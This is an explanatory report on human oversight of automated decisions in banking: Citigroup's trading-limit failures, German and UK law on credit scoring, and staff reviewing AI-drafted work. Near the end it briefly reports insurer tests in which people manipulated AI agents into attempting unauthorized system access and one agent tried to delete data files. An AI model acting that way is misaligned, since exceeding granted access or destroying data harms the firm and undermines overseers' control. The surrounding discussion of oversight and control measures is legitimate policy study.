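A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped the entire order, but Citigroup's London desk did not have one. The New York desk had used one since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion.

Citigroup added the same $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the incident. It also cut the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and began blocking orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading. The firm already applied the 95% limit to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, that limit would have stopped every order in the mistaken basket.

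A hard block works however tired, hurried or confident the trader is, but it also stops orders that are unusual but correct. With a limit of $500 million, for example, the desk could not have offset its whole exposure on May 2 with a single basket. A limit of $4 billion would allow that, but it would also allow a trader to sell $580 million of shares by mistake instead of $58 million. In a basket of 349 stocks, the individual orders would probably be too small to reach the other hard limits, so the firm would again be relying on the trader to read a soft warning.

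The right limit can also change with the market. CitiSmart suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, the Electronic Execution desk raised this limit from 5% to 15%. That was reasonable if ordinary price swings were interrupting valid orders. But nobody reviewed the new limit for two years, and on May 2 CitiSmart suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, fewer than it would have suspended at 5%.

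A firm can keep some room for judgment by letting someone other than the trader approve exceptions. After a costly mistake in 2018, Citigroup began requiring a senior desk head to approve in advance any order with no price limit. But approval takes time, which matters when prices are moving, and a manager who receives too many requests may start approving them without review.

The arrangement also fails if traders can change the limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to a mandatory size limit in another system without knowing that they needed approval, which they did not have. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but any of those could have let through an order that the firm had meant to stop.

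### The fines and later guidance

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The regulators criticized the lack of hard blocks, the overly loose limits, the design of the warning box and the slow response to alerts.

The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used the order system since May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. It treated London's lack of the same limit as the central failing. The Prudential Regulation Authority looked at four years of weak trading controls, which it had repeatedly warned the firm about. It also found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately. Testing an order's path from one system to the next might have revealed what would happen after a trader overrode the soft blocks.

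The German regulator BaFin fined Citigroup's Frankfurt unit another €12,975,000 that month, a penalty that Zawya links to the same trade.

The non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, draws on a 2024 review of the checks firms make before sending orders. Linklaters notes that the review followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. ESMA also expects firms to collect statistics on how often their limits are triggered and to revise the limits periodically. If a firm also recorded what traders did next, it could identify the warnings they almost always dismiss.

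### The $81 trillion credit

In a later mistake, in April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. A hard block on such an amount at the entry screen would not have stopped any valid payments, because no customer could be owed $81 trillion, which Lake puts at more than 1.5 times the market value of the entire S&P 500. By contrast, a hard block on $1 billion share sales could stop valid orders.

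Maker-checker failed to catch the error. As in 2022, someone caught it by looking at a total, in this case the bank's account balances, rather than at the entry itself. Both times, the person spotted the mistake without a warning, but only after it had gone through.

The $81 trillion figure comes from an internal account seen by the Financial Times and from two people familiar with the event. *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that Citigroup confirmed a manual error but not the amount. The bank said it was continuing to eliminate manual processes and automate controls.

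According to The Irish Times, an internal Citigroup report counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no full figures for comparison. Several former regulators and bank risk managers said that near misses this large were unusual. Recovery can be much harder once money has left the bank. In 2020 Citigroup sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, and a two-year legal battle followed.

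## German consumer credit: when the law treats a decision as made by a human

When a German bank refuses a consumer loan, it can be hard to tell whether an employee or the software made the decision. This matters legally because EU data protection law generally forbids companies from making important decisions about people by software alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even when a bank employee handles the application afterwards. But no regulator or court seems to have published a fine or ruling that examined whether a lender's human review was genuine.

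### Who may overrule the traffic light

The German bank's traffic light follows fixed if-then rules. Managers told Züger and colleagues that the system used no machine learning, although some front-line staff called it AI.

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by the Berlin research institute behind the study, reports that front-desk staff have no authority to decide clear cases, those with a green or red light, and make decisions only in exceptional ones. Risk analysts can approve a loan despite a poor rating or refuse one despite a good rating.

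Staff can also take an unusual application out of the automated process. One adviser did not expect the bank to give a mortgage to parents on parental leave until a colleague suggested processing the whole application by hand. This freedom can also hurt applicants. A financial researcher described a lender that will refuse a loan if the employee has a bad gut feeling, even when the data look good.

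The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts before their interviews. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others included staff of the credit bureau SCHUFA and the financial regulator BaFin. The researchers used the transcripts to map who influences a decision on loans of up to about €1 million and what affects those people's judgment.

They list several conditions for effective review. Reviewers need to know what the system can and cannot do, and they need real freedom to decide. The data must be good, and the form must have room for unusual circumstances. Pay matters because a bonus for lending volume encourages more risk than a bonus for accurate forecasts. The way a bank treats mistakes also matters, since an employee who fears punishment for one bad loan may be less willing to go against the recommendation.

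This list is plausible, and the Chinese lender's experience supports the point about incentives. But the researchers did not compare decisions made with and without these conditions, so the study cannot show how much each one matters.

### The ban in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

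A company may still let software decide alone when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must also provide suitable safeguards.

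If a bank employee genuinely takes part before the decision is made, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides alone, an employee may have to reconsider the case when the customer objects.

This gives lenders a reason to involve an employee in the decision even if that person contributes nothing. Züger and colleagues cite critics who object that a company can escape the restrictions by adding an employee who merely approves the system's recommendations.

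### The SCHUFA judgment step by step

*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

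If SCHUFA was right, OQ might never have learned why she was refused. SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision, so it would not have owed her an explanation of one. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court examined the three conditions in Article 22:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
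- **Based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.
- **A significant effect.** The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's application in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The Court concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal. The score still counts as an automated decision if a clerk merely passes on the result, because the credit bureau has already made the decision.

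Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a bank's decision also remains automated if an employee accepts the system's recommendation without further thought. The same reasoning might well apply to a bank's own traffic light, but the Court ruled only on a score that one company passes to another.

The Court also did not say how much reliance on a score is too much, and counting refusals would not settle the question. Suppose 1,000 applicants score too low for a loan, but the score is wrong about 20 of them. Careful reviewers who find all 20 mistakes would still refuse 98% of the applicants, while careless reviewers would refuse all of them. To tell the two groups apart, a court would have to find out what the reviewers looked at and whether they could have decided differently.

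### What a refused customer can ask to know

In a later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

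The Court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could say, "We would have accepted you if you had missed one payment in the past year instead of three." Giving customers the algorithm would not be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

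Such an explanation helps customers point out a mistake. A reviewer needs the same information to judge whether the customer is right, but HIIG found that some bank employees did not know whether their system was rule-based or used AI.

### Germany's new right to a decision by a person

The SCHUFA judgment left the German court to decide whether existing German law authorized scoring. The court had serious doubts, so SCHUFA's business lacked a secure legal basis. The Bundestag responded with section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. According to Omlor's *Problemschwerpunkte des reformierten Verbraucherdarlehensrechts*, the new rules apply from 20 November 2026.

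The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) creates an exception to Article 22 for scores that meet certain conditions. Companies may not calculate these scores from data such as a person's age, sex, name, address, social media data or payments into and out of bank accounts. Companies must explain a score on request. Anyone affected by a decision based on a score may contest the decision, give their own view and obtain a decision by a natural person.

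The legislators expected few people to use this right. They estimated that handling challenges would cost businesses €170,000 a year. At €58.40 an hour, the rate they used for answering information requests, that would pay for about 2,900 hours of work, or about two full-time employees in the whole country, assuming 120 productive hours a month each.

This estimate may be far too low. The legislators assumed the section would affect about a dozen companies, but its wording covers anyone who creates or uses a score to decide on a contract. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a draft because it covered more than the credit bureau scores at issue in the SCHUFA case. If banks' own ratings count, many more refused applicants could ask for a person to decide.

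The data restrictions could also move some of the assessment from software to people. The bank that Züger and colleagues describe uses customers' account transactions in its internal rating. As worded, the restriction covers data used to calculate a score, so an analyst could presumably still read the bank statements. The opposition party AfD instead expected that applicants would consent to the use of their data in order to get better terms.

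### The EU AI Act's requirements from December 2027

The AI Act will also require lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains. Developers will have to design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system.

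These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The Act lists creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, so a bank will have to meet the oversight requirements for an AI system that scores loan applicants. The list excludes AI used only to detect financial fraud, such as the use of stolen cards. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The traffic light in the HIIG study may therefore fall outside the Act, but Article 22 can still apply because it covers any automated processing.

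Awareness of automation bias may also achieve less than legislators hope. In the European Commission's experiment, participants followed a biased AI as often as a fair one even after a warning.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

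A UK lender can now more easily let software refuse an applicant by itself, but it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), explains that under the new rules a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* contrasts a reviewer who has discretion to alter a decision with one who rubber-stamps it. A commentary on recruitment from Chambers adds that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

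The German adviser who must refuse every applicant who gets a red light would probably fail this test. An analyst who can approve the loan and actually considers the case would have a better chance of passing.

UK lenders have less reason than German ones to add a token reviewer, because UK law more readily allows them to automate the decision. They still have some reason to, because the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved. The ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations are inconsistent in how they apply the "meaningful involvement" standard.

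### From legal duties to staff numbers

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, although time largely determines its cost. A hypothetical bank receives 12,000 loan applications a month, and a tenth of them get a yellow light. The bank refuses 3,000 applicants, and 5% of those ask a person to reconsider. If each employee has 120 productive hours a month, the bank would need the following staff.

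| Arrangement | Cases a month | Minutes per case | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee examines every application | 12,000 | 30 | 50 |
| Employee quickly confirms every application | 12,000 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Analyst examines yellow cases | 1,200 | 30 | 5 |
| Employee reconsiders contested refusals | 150 | 60 | 1.3 |

An employee who has two minutes for each application can read little more than the score, yet a bank could say that a person decides every application whether it employs 50 reviewers or three. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. A regulator could check this by dividing the hours reviewers worked by the number of decisions they made.

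Reviewers also need the underlying data and the main reasons for the score, because a reviewer who sees only a red light cannot find an incorrect entry that caused it. They need a way to ask the applicant about facts that the form left out, too.

Employees may have the authority to overrule a system but find it hard to use. DLA Piper warns that they may have to justify disagreeing with the system more thoroughly than agreeing with it. Agreeing is then the quickest way to finish a case when others are waiting. A bank could reduce this problem by asking for a short reason whether the employee agrees or disagrees. The ICO also wants reviewers to be independent, with reporting lines that reflect this.

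Training should cover the particular system, including the kinds of cases it handles badly. HIIG recommends regular technical training for advisers, and especially for risk analysts, so that they neither accept the system's recommendations uncritically nor question them too much.

Override records are useful but can mislead. DLA Piper points out that a very low override rate may mean the system is excellent or staff rely on it too much. To find out which, a bank has to re-check a sample of the decisions that reviewers confirmed. It should also record how often contested refusals end in approval, because frequent reversals suggest that the original process is missing something.

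### A signature or a second look

Critics say that rules like these can add a human signature without improving the decision. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) summarizes three reasons: overseers may trust the system too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. The Commission's experiment supports this concern, and financial supervisors also have doubts about human checks on AI.

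Corrêa and colleagues reply that oversight has other purposes besides catching errors. It provides someone who can answer for a decision, since software cannot be held liable, and who can respond to circumstances that a standard rule ignores. But they think the AI Act only partly achieves these aims. Among other gaps, they criticize its lack of rules on how organizations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. They also warn that explanations can themselves lead people to rely too much on a system.

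The argument from accountability is weak if the accountable person had two minutes to review the case and no power to change the outcome. The bank would have someone to blame, but this would do little for the applicant. Accountability makes more sense if it also covers the managers who set the rules, the caseload and the limits on overrides.

The case for a right to contest is stronger, because an applicant who objects can supply new facts, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else. In the field experiments, people seemed to improve on the software mainly when they had information it lacked. A review after an objection is therefore more likely to help than a routine glance at the score that led to the refusal.

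However, some refused applicants will not know about the right or will try another lender instead. Nobody contests a loan that the bank should have refused, so this kind of review corrects only wrongful refusals. It also fails if the reviewer ignores the new facts and reads the same score again.

### Two fines for unexplained refusals

Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, according to the Enforcement Tracker, because the bank would not give a customer comprehensible reasons after its software rejected their credit card application. The customer had a good credit history and a high income. The authority cited Article 22's safeguards and the transparency rules.

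In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator announced a similar fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) says that software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit, and that the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked. The regulator reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process.

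In both cases, software alone had refused the application, so the regulators did not have to decide how much human review is enough. A token review would be harder to uncover, because the applicant would receive an ordinary refusal and the bank's records would show that an employee had made the decision.

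## Bank staff who check the work of AI systems that write and investigate

In most of the cases so far, staff checked a score, an alert or an order. Banks now also use AI to draft loan files, answer legal documents and write up investigations, which gives reviewers far more to check. Banks report that these systems save a lot of time, but published results rarely include how many mistakes reviewers find. Some supervisors doubt that people can check everything these systems do.

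### Why a draft takes longer to check than a score

A credit proposal may contain a hundred facts and figures, and the ones an AI gets wrong read as fluently as the rest. An AI can also leave out something important, such as a lawsuit mentioned in a note to the accounts of a bakery applying for a loan. A reviewer could check every figure in the draft against its source and find nothing wrong. To notice the lawsuit, the reviewer would have to read the accounts, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

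In an invented example, an analyst needs eight hours to write a proposal with 120 facts and figures, and an AI drafts it in 15 minutes. A reviewer needs two minutes to trace each item to its source, so a full check takes four hours, 16 times as long as the AI took to write the draft. Each month, the bank handles 400 proposals and each employee has 120 productive hours.

| Way of working | Staff time per proposal | Full-time employees | Items traced |
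|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst writes the proposal | 8 hours | 26.7 | – |
| AI drafts, reviewer checks everything | 4 hours | 13.3 | 120 |
| AI drafts, reviewer has half an hour | 30 minutes | 1.7 | 15 |

Using an AI draft halves the work even when a reviewer checks all of it. But a manager who knows that the draft took 15 minutes may find it hard to accept a four-hour review. If three of the 120 items are wrong, a reviewer who traces 15 at random has a 33% chance of finding at least one and almost no chance of finding all three. An experienced reviewer would do better by starting with the items that matter most to the loan.

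Real systems can be just as fast. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, published draft guidance in June 2026 with several examples from unnamed firms. At one insurer, an AI drafts preliminary assessments in about 45 seconds for the underwriting team to review. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month, which take the AI about 50 hours. If the underwriters spent only ten minutes on each draft, they would need about 667 hours a month.

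### What banks have measured

The table describes four uses of AI at banks. Lugo (2026) interviewed accounting advisers about the first for *Banks are using AI to review loans*. *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop* (Morgan, 2025) describes the second, and the other two come from the FSB draft.

| Bank | What the AI does | Who decides | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed US banks | Updates credit scores and property values in files used to estimate loan losses | Staff set the reserve and sign it off | None |
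| Santander in Brazil | Interprets and responds to legal documents of more than 200 pages | Not stated | 77% less work, 99% accuracy |
| Unnamed regional bank | Drafts credit proposals for small and medium-sized businesses | Credit approvers | Drafting time cut from over a day to 15 minutes |
| Unnamed international bank | Proposes rules for detecting fraud | Fraud analysts approve every new rule | Fraud losses down by over 20% |

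None of these results is a catch rate, so they do not reveal whether the people who sign improve the work.

The loan-loss example seems the most cautious because people still decide how much money to set aside for bad loans, but they base that decision on facts the AI has updated. If the AI records a house as worth $350,000 when it would sell for $250,000, a $300,000 loan looks fully covered and the reserve may be too small. The person who signs off the total is unlikely to notice an error in the value of one house. Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told Lugo of no case in which a bank had to correct its accounts because of bad data from an AI model that estimated loan losses. This is only mildly reassuring because banks do not typically let AI make those estimates.

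Santander's figures are the most impressive but also the hardest to interpret. Its teams spent three months training and refining the models with legal experts, and accuracy rose from roughly 66% to over 99%. Morgan, who works for the automation software company Pega, does not explain how the bank measured accuracy. If 99% of documents were entirely correct, one in a hundred would contain a mistake. If 99% of individual answers were correct and each document needed 50 answers, about 40% of documents would contain at least one mistake. A reviewer would need to know which measure the bank used before deciding how closely to read.

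The regional bank's AI extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy", and approvers rated more than 70% of its text as valuable reference material. If one extracted figure in five is wrong, approvers have to check them all. The 15 minutes are then only a small part of the time a proposal takes. The AI matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case, though the FSB does not give the number of cases.

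The fraud rules are probably the easiest of these outputs to check, because a bank can run a proposed rule on last month's payments and count the frauds it would have caught and the honest customers it would have stopped. The AI contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, but the bank does not report how many of the AI's proposals its analysts rejected. Losses could also have fallen for other reasons.

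There is less evidence on money-laundering checks. The FSB draft reports that some institutions save significant time by having AI write investigation narratives, but gives no figures. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, thinks the technology could already fully automate customer checks. Its policy expert Alain Otaegui nevertheless wants banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*.

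### How a better AI can make a reviewer less careful

Crosman reported in *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that by June 2026 bank leaders were starting to worry about workers overlooking the mistakes of an AI that is usually right. Dell'Acqua had already modeled this problem mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), using the example of a recruiter who screens job applicants.

In the model, each applicant is either good or bad, and the AI gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1. From this the recruiter works out P, the chance that the applicant is good:

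P = p s^(a−1) / [p s^(a−1) + (1 − p)(1 − s)^(a−1)]

where p is the share of good applicants and a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the signal is worthless, and as a increases it gets closer to the truth. The recruiter can follow the AI, or can study the application at a cost of C in effort and always reach the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, so studying is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes P toward 0 or 1, so the recruiter studies fewer applications.

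If half the applicants are good and C is 0.1, the model produces these results.

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases in which the recruiter follows the AI | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 84% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 97% | 0.2% |

Errors increase when the AI improves from 75% to 85%, because the recruiter studies fewer applications. They fall again once the AI is good enough to need little help, so the model doesn't imply that a bank with a very accurate AI should replace it with a worse one. The model also overstates the value of human effort, because it assumes that a person who tries always succeeds.

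The recruiter in the model sensibly saves effort when an error is unlikely, but the employer is harmed by the errors and does not benefit from the saved effort. This suggests that a bank could get more careful reviews by rewarding staff for the mistakes they find.

### The experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters online. Each screened 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at math to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter received an AI that was right always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, or received no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and practiced with it first. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

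| Advice | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

These figures combine the average without AI and the estimated effects of each AI. They cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and only the 32 applications after the practice round.

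The clearest result was that recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others. But they were not reliably more accurate than those with the better AI, since the difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). They did better on a second measure, which gave more credit for correct decisions made with confidence, but that result was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

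The recruiters with the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted all its advice. By the override formula used earlier, only about 30% of their overrides were right. Inattention may have made those overrides worse, but poor overrides seem to have been a bigger problem than accepting the AI's advice without checking it.

The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the worse AI caught about 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe when recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so one of the published averages may be misleading.

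This early result comes from outside finance, and the recruiters judged short profiles rather than long drafts. In the European Commission's later experiment, bank staff did no worse with the more accurate of the two AIs, but they largely ignored both, so this is weak evidence against the model.

### Planted errors, rotation and sampling

A bank can plant known mistakes in some drafts and count how many its reviewers find, which directly measures the catch rate for those kinds of mistake. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The bank has to include omissions as well as wrong figures, and remove every planted error before anyone uses the file.

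Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If 1% of drafts contain a real mistake and the bank plants one in another 4%, a reviewer who finds nothing in a hundred drafts has probably not been reading them. The ICO recommends testing reviewers with misleading material for similar reasons, but its recommendation doesn't show that the method works. The closest evidence in these cases comes from the recruiters who expected more errors, who took more time but were not clearly more accurate.

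Rotating reviewers between tasks would make sense if long sessions made them careless. Dell'Acqua found little difference in accuracy between the first and second halves of the main task, although recruiters worked faster in the second. The whole task took about an hour, so this is weak evidence about an eight-hour day. The evidence on fatigue at the Chinese small-business lender was also weak. Rotation also has a drawback, because reviewers new to a task may not know the AI's usual mistakes.

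Sampling by risk has the best practical case. The bank in the invented example could fully check its 60 largest loans and a random 20 of the other 340. This would take 320 hours, or 2.7 full-time employees, only one more than it would need to spend half an hour on every proposal. The random sample matters because the bank may be wrong about which loans are safe. If 5% of the smaller proposals contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one.

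The FSB draft recommends periodic spot checks of AI-written text and human approval for transactions above a certain value. It also advises firms to reward staff for the quality of their reviews and to investigate those who approve everything without changes. These suggestions are sensible, but the draft does not report any tests of whether they reduce errors.

### Job cuts and the next generation of reviewers

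Banks outside the Netherlands are also planning to cut the staff who do this work. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030 as it adopts AI. HSBC is considering cutting about 20,000 jobs, on the assumption that AI will let it shrink its middle and back offices. Nordea plans to cut up to 1,500. In the US, Goldman Sachs's chief operating officer, John Waldron, called the bank's operations a "human assembly line" that was ready for automation, Insurance Journal reports.

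These plans and ambitions may not come true. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, sees no sign in the statistics of the productivity boom that would let companies replace large numbers of people with AI. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation expects labor shortages and strong unions to lead European banks to retrain people instead.

If the cuts happen, banks could lose the jobs in which people learn to review. An analyst who has assembled a few hundred loan files knows what a complete one contains and may notice that the bakery's lawsuit is missing, when someone who has only read finished drafts might not. The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, lists the loss of workers' skills among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

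Dell'Acqua argues that experience matters because experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the worse AI. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this, and recruiters rated their own experience. Experienced recruiters also did worse than others with the AI that was always right, because they overrode it more. A bank could keep some of the skill by having junior staff write a share of the files themselves and then compare their versions with the AI's. This would take eight hours per file in the invented example, but the bank would also learn what its AI leaves out.

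### Supervisors who doubt that people can check everything

An AI agent, which carries out a task of several steps with little direction, is even harder to review than a system that only writes. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, spending a minute to approve each one would occupy 14 full-time employees, and they could not understand much about an action in that time.

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a forum of central bankers that relying on a person to check all of an AI agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). She suggested that "more sophisticated governance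 and accountability frameworks" might be needed (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records that, at meetings in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers wanted more emphasis on testing AI systems, monitoring them and limiting what they can do. These firms would save money if regulators required fewer human checks, but they may still be right about what human reviewers can manage.

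The FSB draft calls it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight. For AI agents, it recommends banning some actions outright, requiring approval for others, restricting access to payment systems and keeping a way to shut the agent down. It accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, but people remain accountable. Like Citigroup's hard blocks, the bans and access limits don't depend on anyone paying attention.

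In the final version, the FSB asks for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Reviewers therefore have good reason not to treat an agent like a junior colleague, whose mistakes a manager can often predict. DIGIT describes one insurer's tests in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

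Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check AI work at many points along a chain of tasks, not only at the end, Insurance Journal reports. Even a low error rate adds up over many steps. If an AI completes each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 10% of the finished files will contain at least one error. A reviewer who sees only the polished report may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

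Monitoring outcomes differs less from approving every action than it seems to, because the bank still has to know which outcomes were wrong. For a loan file or an investigation report, someone usually has to read the sources to find out. Fewer reviewers might be enough for this, but each would need hours per case and enough experience to do the work without the AI.
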